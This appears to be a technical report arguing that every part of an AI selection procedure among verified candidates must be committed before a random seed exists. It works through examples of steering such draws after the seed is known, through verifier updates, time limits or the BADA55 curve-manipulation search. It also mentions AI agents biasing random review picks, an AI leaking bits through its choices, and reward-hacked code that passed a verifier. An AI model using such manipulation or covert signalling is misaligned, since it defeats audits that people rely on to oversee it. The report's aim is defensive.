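# Committing the whole AI selection procedure in advance, beyond the candidate list

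## Random selection among verified candidates and what a fixed list leaves open

An AI system that has to produce a plan, a control policy or a program can usually produce many that would work. Some proposals for safe AI put a checking program between the system and the world. The checker discards every option it cannot certify as safe, and a random number then determines which of the remaining options is used, so that no person or machine can steer the choice.

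Whoever runs the selection can let outsiders check the pick by publishing the numbered list of options first and then taking the random number from a public source. But the winner also depends on the checker, the definition of safety, the odds for each option and the arithmetic that turns the number into a pick. Someone who can still adjust one of these after seeing the random number can often change the winner. Committing the whole procedure in advance means publishing a tamper-evident fingerprint of every part of it, including the list, before the random number exists.

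### Why draw at random when every option has passed

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a system or an output against the specification, using the world model to predict consequences, and produces evidence that others can audit, which is a proof in the best case and otherwise something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of failure. In one example, the system screens DNA orders. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the system approves a sequence only if its risk of harmful use is verifiably below a conservative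 bound.

A specification of this kind works as a pass mark. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to be fully satisfiable, because a target with no upper limit keeps up the pressure to optimise. But more than one option will usually pass. The candidate list is the numbered options on offer, and the accepted set is the options that pass. If the accepted set has a hundred members, someone or something has to choose among them.

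The choice among the hundred candidates can still matter, even though all of them have been verified as safe. The verifier has shown that each one meets the specification under the world model, but the specification may omit something that people care about. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, uses the engineering terms "verification" for whether one built the system right and "validation" for whether one built the right system. A verifier addresses only the first question. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two can be large. They call "harm" a vague predicate with disputed edge cases, and they warn that a measurable stand-in for it can track it well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

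This already happens with programs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned reward whenever a formal verifier passed its code. Some of the logged code passed without doing the intended task. One specification was so loose that a trivial implementation met it. Another exposed a helper function that computed the required answer, so a program could call it instead of implementing the intended algorithm. The verifier worked correctly in both cases. The diagnostic analysis covered only selected logs, so it gives no rate for such failures, but it shows that an accepted set can contain options nobody wanted.

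Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of the 100 accepted candidates have a defect that the specification omits, and that the operator (the person, organisation or AI system that runs the selection and might want to influence it) wants one of those three in use. An operator with a free choice can always select one of them, but an even draw has only a 3 in 100 chance of doing so. A free choice among 100 options can also carry a message of about 6.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100) to anyone who watches the selections, which matters if the operator is an AI system that is not supposed to be sending messages. Using an outside number to make the draw prevents the operator from sending messages this way.

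Taking the highest scorer may not be neutral, because a plan that skips a requirement nobody wrote down may score well by skipping it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, make a related argument about groups of AI models, some of which may be malicious. They don't pick the "best" answer, because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the lowest few probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average across all the models. As long as "the lowest few" doesn't cover all the models, an answer that only one model would ever give has a numerator of zero, so the algorithm never releases it. After a set number of failed attempts, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe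 answer is at most that number of attempts times the average risk of the safest few models. Their suspicion of the top-ranked option carries over to a random draw over verified candidates, but their protection does not, because it comes from agreement between models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers related methods, including quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few per cent of actions, and rejects them as unlikely to be worthwhile because they restrict all of the system's planning. A similar objection applies here, since an average accepted candidate will score lower than the best one. If the best candidate's extra score reflects real quality, random selection loses some of that quality, though a designer can recover part of it by giving better candidates better odds. If the extra score comes from a gap in the specification, the designer should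 want to lose it. The designer can't tell from the score which case applies. Random selection also doesn't help when every candidate on the list has the same defect.

### Hashes, commitments, seeds and beacons

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common standard SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, even a tiny edit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. Anyone who has a file's earlier hash can therefore check whether the file has changed.

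A commitment fixes content before its owner reveals it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two standard properties. Binding means that the owner cannot later open the commitment to different content, and hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the content until it is opened. A plain hash is enough for binding. For hiding, the owner adds a secret random value before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash likely guesses and compare. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an insurance company that passes an audit of its model and might then quietly serve customers a different one. A commitment to the model, made as part of the audit, prevents the switch. This relies on binding, which a fair draw also needs. Hiding matters when the operator has reasons to keep the candidates or the verifier secret.

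The seed is the public random value that decides the draw. A good source is a randomness beacon, a service that issues fresh random values on a schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses the beacon network drand, which emits a value every three seconds. Many independently run machines jointly produce each value, and nobody can predict it as long as fewer than a threshold number of them collude. Anyone can later check that the value is genuine, and each time slot has only one valid value.

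Asking an AI system to "choose at random" is no substitute for an actual random draw. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), AI agents had to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random regardless of content. In 2,304 answers without supplied randomness, four models chose review 78 times, each time following a pattern in the request's identifier, such as a request number divisible by 100. When the requests had no identifiers, the models tested never chose review in 384 tries. Whoever assigned the identifiers could therefore have decided which requests were reviewed.

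### The procedure as one function

It helps to write the whole selection as a single computation that takes nine inputs and returns the chosen candidate $c$:

$$c = F(L, V, S, W, D, T, M, E, r)$$

| Symbol | Input | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | Candidate list | Which options stand for selection, and under which numbers |
| $V$ | Verifier and its settings | How the check runs, including software version and time limit |
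| $S$ | Safety specification | What a candidate must guarantee, with its numerical thresholds |
| $W$ | World model | The environment in which the guarantee has to hold |
| $D$ | Weighting distribution | The odds for each accepted candidate |
| $T$ | Tie-breaking rule | The order of candidates with equal scores |
| $M$ | Seed-to-choice mapping | The exact computation from seed to a single candidate |
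| $E$ | Exception rule | What happens if, say, the verifier crashes or the beacon goes silent |
| $r$ | Seed | The public random value |

First, $V$ checks each member of $L$ against $S$ and $W$ to produce the accepted set, with $E$ covering any check that fails to finish. Then $T$ and $D$ arrange the accepted set and assign odds to its members, and $M$ uses $r$ to pick one.

An operator who publishes the list and waits for a beacon has fixed $L$ and $r$, but seven other inputs remain open. A fair draw guarantees that each accepted candidate wins with the probability that $D$ assigns to it only if nobody chose those other inputs in light of $r$, because that probability applies before the seed is known. Once the seed is public, it is a constant, so the operator can privately run $F$ under several versions of $V$ or $T$, look at the winners, and then announce which version was official.

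An open choice is any part of the procedure that the operator can still settle in more than one plausible way at that stage. The definition is limited to plausible ways because the dangerous changes are small ones with good reasons behind them. Everyone would notice if a verifier suddenly rejected everything except the operator's favourite.

### A hundred candidates and a software update

Suppose an operator publishes a list of 100 candidates, numbered 1 to 100, together with its hash. Under the published rule, the operator divides the seed by the number of accepted candidates, takes the remainder, adds one, and chooses the candidate at that position in the accepted set. The beacon then emits the seed 123456789.

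| Verifier's verdicts | Number accepted | Remainder | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 100 | 89 | Candidate 90 |
| Candidate 100 fails | 99 | 27 | Candidate 28 |
| Candidates 99 and 100 fail | 98 | 15 | Candidate 16 |

Suppose the operator's current verifier passes all 100 candidates, so candidate 90 should win, but the operator would prefer candidate 28. A new release of the verifier happens to reject candidate 100. Such a release would not be unusual. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026), a programming language and proof checker, fixed a bug that could make the core of the checker accept a proof of a false statement. The operator installs the update, reruns the check, finds 99 accepted candidates and announces candidate 28 as the winner.

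Candidates 28 and 90 passed under both versions. The update changed only the verdict on candidate 100, which wins under neither version. An outsider can confirm that the list matches its published hash, that the seed matches the beacon, and that 123456789 divided by 99 leaves a remainder of 27. The operator chose the winner without forging anything, by deciding after the seed came out whether to install an update that had a good reason to exist.

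The result also depends on which candidate drops out. If the update had rejected candidate 5 and kept candidate 100, the accepted set would again have had 99 members, but every candidate after number 5 would have moved up one place, putting candidate 29 in position 28. The remainder rule is especially sensitive to a single changed verdict. Other mappings are less sensitive, though under any of them the winner changes if the winner itself fails the check.

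### What a fair tax audit has to fix first

The same problem of timing comes up in public lotteries that have nothing to do with AI. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* is a blog post prompted by the news that the US tax agency had picked both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former leaders of the FBI, for a rare and supposedly random kind of audit. The odds for any one taxpayer were roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000. The post's author asks how the agency could prove that such a selection was random, and answers that it would have to publish three things while the seed is still unknown:

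- the list of names in a specified order, so that each name has a number;
- the algorithm that turns a seed into numbers in that range, each with equal probability;
- the method for computing the seed, which has to be verifiable, unpredictable and out of reach of anyone who might cheat.

An agency that could reorder the list or change the algorithm afterwards could steer the draw toward a particular person. The post is equally strict about honest corrections. It rejects even a genuine fix once the seed is out, because somebody who notices an error early could wait for the result and report the error only if the result is unwelcome. The author warns that nobody else had reviewed the design, but this part is simple enough for a reader to check. In the example above, a person who knew that the old verifier was wrong about candidate 100 could have stayed quiet until the beacon's output was published.

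In the tax case, those three items cover nearly everything, because every name on the list takes part. The list even handles unequal odds, since a taxpayer who should face double the chance of selection gets two entries. In an AI selection, a published list doesn't settle which candidates take part, because that also depends on the verifier, the specification and the world model.

### How far AI researchers have already stated the requirement

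By late 2026, AI researchers had published several parts of the requirement, but the full requirement does not appear in any of the closest AI designs. Schemes that check AI computations commonly commit first and sample afterwards. In *VeriLLM* (2025), which deals with language models running on other people's machines, each machine commits to its internal results before the protocol determines which positions to inspect. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training runs, also puts the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable runs into a public record before the run starts. This settles one threshold in an audit, but a selection among candidates has many more parts to settle.

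The protocol of Karamuk and colleagues is the closest in form. A data holder who wants to prove that a sample of a private dataset is random signs a commitment to every item. The same signed object contains the sampling rate, the selection mode, the format version and the reference point that determines which beacon value will be used. A written specification defines the encoding down to the byte, so independent programs draw the same sample. In the terms used above, this fixes $L$, $M$ and the source of $r$. But the protocol samples data for inspection, and every committed item enters the draw, with no step in which a verifier admits some items and excludes others.

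de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, come nearest in purpose. They want to stop an AI agent from steering which options reach a human decision-maker in banking. A component outside the agent's control generates the candidates and freezes the list, the agent may only score and explain them, and a fixed series of filters ends in a weighted lottery. The system commits to the random value before scoring begins and reveals it at the moment of selection. It also takes a snapshot of the constraints and fixes the order of the steps. Their threat model, however, assumes that the agent cannot change the rules. That is reasonable when the agent is the only suspect, but it leaves out an operator who runs the filters and might adjust them. What the system commits to is the random value, so an outsider has no hash of the filters to compare with the ones that actually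 ran.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the plan for a British government research programme, the one most closely tied to guaranteed safe AI. It proposes that some safety certificates could be records of a randomised computation, and that checking one would include confirming that its randomness came from a verifiable beacon. It does not propose using a beacon to choose among certified candidates. The plan also calls for version control of world models and specifications, with incremental updates to both. This is sensible engineering, but it means that several versions of $S$ and $W$ may well exist at the time of any draw, and each could reasonably be considered the current one.

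This report therefore synthesizes the full requirement, which is that $V$, $S$, $W$, $D$, $T$, $M$ and $E$ all go into a public commitment along with $L$ before anyone can know $r$. The parts of this requirement come mostly from older fields: cryptographic standards, the lotteries that fill committees and citizens' assemblies, research on accountable algorithms, and formal verification.

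## How much control an open choice gives after the draw

In the software-update example, which had a hundred candidates, the operator could see the seed and then announce either candidate 90 under the old verifier or candidate 28 under the new one. How much control such a choice gives the operator depends on how many similar choices are open at once and how rare the desired outcome is.

### The reachable set

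Let θ stand for one complete setting of all the open choices, and call the collection of plausible settings the menu, Θ. Each setting turns the function $F$ into a complete procedure $F_\theta$, which needs only the seed to produce a winner. The reachable set for a seed $r$ contains every candidate that some procedure on the menu would select:

$$R(r) = \{F_\theta(r) : \theta \in \Theta\}$$

With two verifier versions to choose from, the reachable set for the seed 123456789 is {28, 90}. If a third version that rejects candidates 99 and 100 is also plausible, the set also includes candidate 16. The draw binds the operator only if the reachable set has exactly one member. If it has more, the operator makes the final pick from that shortlist.

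Some open choices, such as the log's file name, do no harm because they never change the winner. Most choices that look just as minor do change it. Under the remainder rule, dividing by 99 instead of 100 gives the same winner for only 1 seed in 100, so the decision about the update changes the winner for the other 99.

An operator who wants one of three defective candidates gains nothing from being able to reach twenty candidates if none of the three is among them. Avoiding a candidate is much easier. If the operator dislikes 3 of the 100 candidates, a single spare procedure will almost always let them avoid all three, because two independent procedures will both select a disliked candidate with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or about 1 in 1,100.

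### From the number of procedures to the chance of success

Each independent yes-or-no question left open doubles the number of possible procedures. Suppose an operator has left ten unsettled, such as whether to install an update, whether a check that runs out of time gets a second try, and whether to list the candidates in ascending or descending order. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete procedures, which give the operator up to 1,024 draws to pick from, even though the ten questions look minor to an outsider. Trying them all need not take much work, because most of the work is in verification, and procedures that differ only in order or rounding can reuse the same verdicts.

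Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone knows the seed, that a given procedure selects a candidate the operator wants. Let $K$ be the number of procedures on the menu. If they behave like independent draws, each one misses with probability $1-p$, and all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^K$. The operator's chance of success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) applies this formula to a body that picks one encryption standard from $N$ options, when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them has a weakness that only the body knows about. The paper also gives the shortcut $N\varepsilon$, which is accurate only when the product is well below 1. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $N$ = 1,024, the full formula gives 0.64, while the shortcut gives 1.02, which can't be a probability.

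The table applies the full formula to two targets. The 3-in-100 target matches the earlier illustration of three defective candidates among a hundred.

| Open yes-or-no choices | Procedures ($K$) | Chance of reaching a 3-in-100 target | Chance of reaching a 1-in-1,000 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 22% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 62% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 128 | 98% | 12% |
| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64% |

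Real alternatives often aren't independent. For a large random seed, the remainders after dividing by 100 and by 99 are practically independent because the two numbers have no common factor. But the remainders after dividing by 100 and by 98 are related because both divisors are even. An odd seed leaves an odd remainder either way, so the winner always has an even number, as candidates 90 and 16 did.

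A cruder guarantee survives without independence. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$P(\text{some procedure on the menu reaches the target}) \le Kp$$

If each of eight procedures has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the target, the chance that at least one hits it is at most 0.8%, however the procedures are related. If their chances differ, the upper limit is the sum of those chances.

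Dependence can also help the operator. Imagine 1,000 accepted candidates and 1,000 procedures that differ only in the number they add to the remainder, wrapping round at the end of the list. Each procedure is fair by itself. Together they select every candidate exactly once, so the operator can reach any target with certainty, where 1,000 independent procedures would reach a given candidate 63% of the time. If all 1,000 procedures always agreed, the chance would stay at 0.1%. (The factor $K$ also loosens the guarantees of quantilizers, which the section on the weighting distribution works out.)

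Both results assume that nobody can add to the menu once the seed is known. The probability $p$ describes a procedure that exists before the seed does. Someone who has read the seed can write a procedure to fit it, such as "add 61 to the remainder", and succeed every time with that one procedure. So $K$ has to count every procedure the operator could plausibly have announced, including those nobody else hears about.

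If the operator has unlimited options after the draw, they can bring their chance of getting the result they want as close to certainty as they like. A single free-text label gives them that many options. Suppose the operator hashes the seed together with a name for the selection round and hasn't published the name before the draw. "Round 4", "round four" and "Round 4 (final)" will give unrelated winners. To get a result that has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the operator needs to try about 1,000 names on average, which takes a laptop well under a second.

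### A million respectable procedures

Elliptic-curve cryptography, on which most encryption now relies, provides the best evidence of how large $K$ can get when every procedure has to look respectable. It needs a curve, which here means an equation, $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, calculated modulo a large prime. A standards body usually picks the numbers in the equation and everyone else uses them. Researchers know how to break some curves, and public tests screen those out.

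In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014, expanded in 2015), Bernstein, Chou and colleagues suppose that the body picking the curve knows of a further weakness that affects a small fraction of the curves that pass every public test. They ask whether that body could get a weak curve adopted, given the kind of justification that the public demands. They wrote the paper as mock advice to the saboteur, and they take no position on whether anyone has sabotaged an existing standard.

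In the late 1990s the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied curves whose coefficients came from hashing a published "seed", an input that the designer picks without using a beacon. The hash stops a designer from working backwards from a wanted curve to a seed, but it doesn't stop the designer from trying many seeds. Bernstein and colleagues did this with 41 graphics cards. Within 7 hours they found a seed whose curve passed the public tests and whose coefficient $b$ began with eight hexadecimal digits of their choosing, which happens by luck once in 2³² curves.

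In 2005 Brainpool, a German consortium, replaced the unexplained seeds with digits of π and e. Cryptographers call such values "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". They seem to leave a designer no alternatives to search through, because nobody can choose the digits of π or e.

The study's main experiment tested that impression. The team had no real weakness to plant, so they used a harmless stand-in, deciding in advance to call a curve "vulnerable" if the string BADA55 appeared anywhere in the coefficient $a$. In their setup $a$ had 128 hexadecimal digits, so the six-digit string had 123 possible positions, each matching with probability 1 in 2²⁴. The chance that a given curve would qualify was therefore about 123/2²⁴, or about 2⁻¹⁷ (roughly 1 in 136,000). Then they varied the details of a Brainpool-like procedure.

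| Detail | Options they used |
|---|---|
| Bit position at which to start reading the constant | 3, which gave slightly more than 2 distinct results on average |
| Truncating or rounding the constant | 2, worth a factor of 1.5 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and placement of the counter | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| Pattern linking the inputs for $a$ and $b$ | 8 |
| Natural constant | 17, nearly doubled by allowing reciprocals |

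Multiplying the rounded factors gives about 880,000. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that they went through approximately 2²⁰ procedures, or just over a million. The total is this large because the choices multiply, even though no single row is alarming.

A designer could also give a plausible reason for each option. They could defend the old hash function SHA-1 as Brainpool's own choice, SHA-256 as the widely deployed standard, and SHA3-512 as the newest standard at its highest security level. They could defend truncation as simple and rounding as normal practice in mathematics. A long hash input "covers" more curves, which sounds like a benefit even though the designer will publish only one.

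Each procedure counts upward from a starting value and outputs the first curve that passes the public tests. The team looked for BADA55 among a procedure's trial curves, ran the public tests on any hit, and then replayed the procedure from the start to check that no earlier curve passed. With a million procedures and odds of 1 in 136,000, the expected number of successes would be about eight if every procedure ran to completion, and the team reports "quite a few". They presented one of these as an improvement on Brainpool. It starts from cos(1), on the grounds that earlier standards had already used e, arctan(1) and sin(1).

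The researchers also published a second success with the same string, this time starting from e. They knew that their own choice of string was open. Without the second success, a reader could have suspected them of running a small search, noticing an amusing string in the results, and claiming afterwards to have been looking for it.

Neves (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, answers a mailing-list message about the first examples in which Trevor Perrin noted that the string was a 1-in-2¹⁷ event, although its creators had claimed "one-in-a-million". The larger claim still roughly holds, because by the formula above, a million independent procedures reach a one-in-a-million target about 63% of the time. Bernstein and Lange (2024), in their later survey *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, report that there are more than a billion possible Brainpool-like curves and that the team had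 computed more than a million of them.

Bernstein and colleagues also report, from experience rather than an experiment, that people who see one such procedure typically notice a few ways it could have been different and find it inconceivable that there could be a million alternatives. *Nonstandard errors* (2024) provides a measured parallel. In that study, 164 research teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. The choices they made along the way added sizable variation to the results, and the participants underestimated it. Guessing the spread of results is a different task from listing alternative procedures, but an outsider who estimates $K$ by intuition will probably still guess too low, which makes the bound $Kp$ too low as well.

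### From curves to candidate lists

Once a beacon's output has appeared, the operator of a draw can try every procedure in private before announcing one. A curve designer can do the same with the digits of e, which are already public and fixed.

Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015), in *Trap Me If You Can*, proposed generating a new curve from the results of national lotteries in several countries, so that the seed would be random and outside the designers' control. The project's website, CryptoExperts' *An elliptic curve everyone can trust*, demonstrates the method with a fully published program and a practice curve made from lottery draws of autumn 2015. The designers warn readers there not to trust the practice curve, because they wrote the procedure in December, when they already knew the draws, and a reader can't rule out that they shaped it to fit. For the real curve, they published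 hashes of the design on 27 January 2016 and of the list of draws on 29 January, before the first draw on 1 February.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to excuses. The public sees only the curve designer's final procedure, so the designer never has to explain a change. An operator who has already published a candidate list and a selection rule would struggle to justify switching hash functions the day after the draw. For the parts that the operator has published, $K$ may be close to 1 even without a formal commitment, provided that somebody kept a copy. But a change needs an excuse only if outsiders know the earlier setting. If the operator never published the verifier's version or its time limit, nobody will see a change, so the operator can change them as freely as the curve designer could.

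Outcomes are also less likely to be independent in an AI selection than in curve generation. Because of hashing, two curve procedures that differ in one detail give unrelated curves, but two versions of a verifier will often agree on every candidate and produce the same winner. The formula that assumes independent draws can therefore overstate the operator's chances in an AI selection, and $Kp$ is the safer figure to quote.

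However, the operator usually needs far less luck. BADA55 needed a 1-in-136,000 event, while an operator who would be happy with any of three candidates in a hundred needs only five independent yes-or-no choices to have a better than even chance. Those five choices give thirty-two alternatives, so designers of AI selection procedures should not be much reassured that a million alternatives would be far-fetched in this setting.

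### Whether a "natural" choice needs a commitment

An operator may reply that there is nothing to commit to, because every part of the procedure is standard, including the current verifier, the usual hash function and the obvious way of numbering a list. SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a page on a website that rates elliptic curves, makes a similar argument about how curves are generated. It ranks generation processes by how few different curves each could have produced. In a "fully rigid" process, the designer explains every choice, for instance by taking the smallest number that passes all the tests. The designer can still choose the criteria, but the page predicts that public research will converge on those.

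Rigidity does shrink the menu. Bernstein and colleagues estimated how many curves a saboteur could defend under increasingly strict public demands:

| What the public insists on | Curves a saboteur could defend |
|---|---|
| Coefficients that come from hashing a published seed | As many as the saboteur can afford to try |
| Coefficients derived from a natural constant | About 2²⁰ procedures searched, more than 2³⁰ possible |
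| The smallest coefficients that pass the tests | 294,912 |
| The fastest curve that meets the security requirements | Fewer than 960 |

They knew of no proposal that reduces the number to one. Gil (2015), in *How rigid is rigid enough?*, made a separate count for one range of sizes, using a stricter standard for what is reasonable, and found 22 primes and 6 ways of choosing the remaining number, for 132 combinations. That might be rigid enough for curves if hidden weaknesses are very rare, but not for a list of a hundred candidates, because at least one of 132 independent procedures would reach a 3-in-100 target 98% of the time.

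Neves objected to rigidity because of when the requirements are set. Explaining a choice shows that it is reasonable, but other reasonable choices may have been available, and a designer who dislikes the outcome can add a requirement that excludes it. Efficiency is a convenient justification for this, because the facts about what is efficient keep changing. Neves concluded that rigidity makes sense only if someone defines the process ahead of time, preferably someone other than the curve's designers. In an AI selection, "we use the current version of the verifier" is a natural rule with the same problem, since the current version can change between the publication of the list and the draw.

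A written procedure can also leave more open than its authors realise. When Bernstein and colleagues programmed the procedure in Brainpool's 2005 standard, it failed to produce the curves printed in that standard at every size below the largest. A 2010 document describes the procedure that does produce them. When a trial value of $b$ fails one particular test, the 2005 version goes back for a new $a$, while the 2010 version keeps $a$ and tries the next $b$. Both approaches are natural, but they lead to different curves. The team found no mention of the mismatch in Brainpool's documents.

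An innocent-sounding explanation given afterwards doesn't help either. After the first version of the study appeared, Jerry Solinas, who had supplied the NSA's curves, told the researchers by email that the seeds came from hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", with a counter attached. He could not remember the exact wording. Bernstein and Lange report in their 2024 survey that they tried many variants without finding it. They add that finding it would prove nothing, because varying the names, punctuation, capitals, size of the raise and counter format gives far more than a billion plausible versions. A saboteur could have searched through these variants as easily as through random numbers.

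Committing before the seed exists makes most of this argument unnecessary. Johannes Merkle, in *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*, considered a curve derived from stock prices on a future date and expected critics to keep asking why the designers had picked the hash function SHA-512. But if the designers published that choice before the prices existed, they can't have picked it to suit the prices, whatever their reasons were. Likewise, a hash function committed in advance gives the operator of an AI selection no control over the draw, even if nobody can explain the choice, as long as the mapping gives each candidate its proper odds and the operator can't publish several commitments and later point to the most convenient. Without a commitment, an operator who had chosen SHA-256 could switch to SHA3-256 after seeing that it gave a preferred result, and justify the switch by calling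 SHA3-256 the more modern standard.

Maxwell (2016), in *Million Dollar Curve*, a mailing-list post about the lottery project, came to a similar view. Maxwell's scheme for a public random value begins by fixing exactly how the value will be used, in a document with a known hash, which is ideally a program that carries out the remaining steps automatically. Maxwell still named two main ways bias could enter. It could enter through the construction of that document, or through a participant who disliked the result and pretended to have lost a secret key needed to complete it.

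## The verifier version and its settings

In the software-update example, two versions of one program gave the operator a choice of two winners. A real verifier has many more parts that can vary, including the solver it calls, the libraries it loads, its time and memory limits, the precision of its arithmetic and the machine it runs on. Each can change the verdict on the same candidate, and outsiders rarely know how an operator has set them.

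### Pass, fail and unknown

Many verifiers look for a counterexample. They write the claim "this candidate does something forbidden" as a set of logical and arithmetical statements and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether all the statements can be true at once. If they can't, no counterexample exists and the candidate passes. If they can, the solver supplies an example and the candidate fails. The solver returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or stops without an answer.

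For neural networks, the verifier usually computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every input in some region. If the whole range is acceptable, the network passes. Otherwise the verifier splits the region and bounds the output on each piece more tightly, continuing until it has covered the whole region, found a counterexample or run out of time.

A verifier is sound if every candidate it passes meets the specification, and complete if it passes every candidate that does. An unsound verifier can give a wrong verdict, while one that reaches its time limit gives no verdict and leaves the candidate "unknown". The cautious rule is to exclude every "unknown" candidate from the accepted set, so that a missing verdict can't let anything unsafe through. But a missing verdict still changes which candidates enter the draw, so it is just as useful as a wrong one to an operator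 who wants to steer the selection.

*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a solver can fail to reach a verdict. It uses three statements: f(x+1) is greater than f(x) for every x, f(0) is greater than 0, and f(3) is less than 0. They can't all be true, and a solver can show this by substituting 0, 1 and 2 for x in the first statement. But a solver could keep substituting forever, so solvers cap the length of a chain of substitutions. With a cap of 3, the solver finds the contradiction, but with a cap of 2 it returns "unknown".

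The order of the search can matter as much as the cap. Suppose a fourth statement also leads to f(2) in one step, but the solver counts that step as three because steps of that kind take more computation. If the solver reaches f(2) this way first, it may record f(2) as three steps deep, which leaves no room under a cap of 3 for the last substitution. On the ordinary route, it records f(2) as two steps deep and finishes the proof.

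### Reordered files, internal seeds and solver upgrades

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how often accidents like this decide the outcome. They took 17,043 queries from six verified software projects. For each query they generated 60 variants by shuffling its statements, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's internal seed, which controls the solver's random choices and is unrelated to the seed of the draw. None of these changes affects the right answer. The solver had 60 seconds per variant, and a query counted as unstable if, roughly, the solver proved between 5% and 95% of its variants. The newest solver version was unstable on 2.6% of the queries, and on 5.0% in the worst project. Upgrading the solver often made a project less stable.

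Every query in the study should have passed, so these are all missing verdicts. They are common enough to matter. If each of 100 candidates needed one query, and each query independently had a 2.6% chance of being unstable, the list would contain at least one unstable candidate about 93% of the time ($1-0.974^{100}$).

Some tools produce far fewer unstable queries. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) includes a run of Mariposa on projects written with Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. Mariposa found no unstable queries among 363 in one project and 5 among 1,472 in another. At the second project's rate, the 93% falls to about 29%, but a realistic candidate would probably need many queries, which would raise the figure again.

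Harder problems tend to be less stable. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the statements of queries from three sources and ran 60,000 variants on two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. Under Z3, 29% of hard queries from model checking (which looks for reachable error states) were unstable, compared with none of the randomly chosen queries from symbolic execution (which explores a program's possible paths).

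Changing the solver can matter more than reordering the file. On the hard symbolic-execution queries, Z3 finished 99% of the variants in time and cvc5 only 12%. Selection explains part of this gap, because Evans and colleagues called a query hard if at least one of the two solvers had timed out on it. But an operator could select queries the same way.

Instability may be temporary. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suggested in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* that much of it comes from fixable engineering faults. They have since fixed one, the ambiguous step-counting in the example above, and Z3 has included the fix since version 5.0. On 5,500 variants of 55 queries from a collection of known problem cases, "unknown" results fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts also fell slightly, so passes, calculated by subtraction, rose from 3,198 to 3,692.

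The new version is plainly better, so an operator could easily use it to excuse a late upgrade like the one in the software-update example. An operator could also defend trimming the query file, because Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant background facts.

### From 60 seconds to 120

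Researchers use a wide range of time limits. Most of the developers in the Mariposa projects gave the solver less than 30 seconds, while Evans and colleagues allowed twenty minutes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest between verifiers that caps the total time limit for each set of problems at six hours. One set has 186 problems about networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, so its limit in 2026 was 116 seconds per problem, which adds up to just under six hours. Some checks don't finish even with a longer limit. When the creator of another problem set ran the contest's winning tool on 60,000 checks of image classifiers, 2,994 hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

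Suppose an operator has 100 candidates and the same seed as before, 123456789. Ninety-four candidates pass within a few seconds. Candidates 7, 23, 41 and 66 need 62, 70, 85 and 118 seconds, and candidates 80 and 92 never finish. The operator has published the list and the remainder rule but no time limit.

| Setting | Possible justification | Number accepted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | The limit in the Mariposa experiments | 94 | Candidate 11 |
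| 60 seconds, with one retry on a new internal seed | A single run can be unlucky | 95 | Candidate 15 |
| 75 seconds | A quarter extra for a slower machine | 96 | Candidate 22 |
| 116 seconds | A limit from an international contest | 97 | Candidate 40 |
| 120 seconds | A round two minutes | 98 | Candidate 16 |

(The second row assumes that the retry gets candidate 7 through in time but none of the others.)

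Raising the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds moves four candidates from "unknown" to "pass" and changes the winner from candidate 11 to candidate 16. All five possible winners pass within seconds under every setting, so no choice of setting looks as if it was made to favour the winner. A longer limit is more thorough, while a shorter one uses less compute. If the verifier is sound, no setting admits an unsafe candidate, so a critic who knew only the final setting would have no grounds to object.

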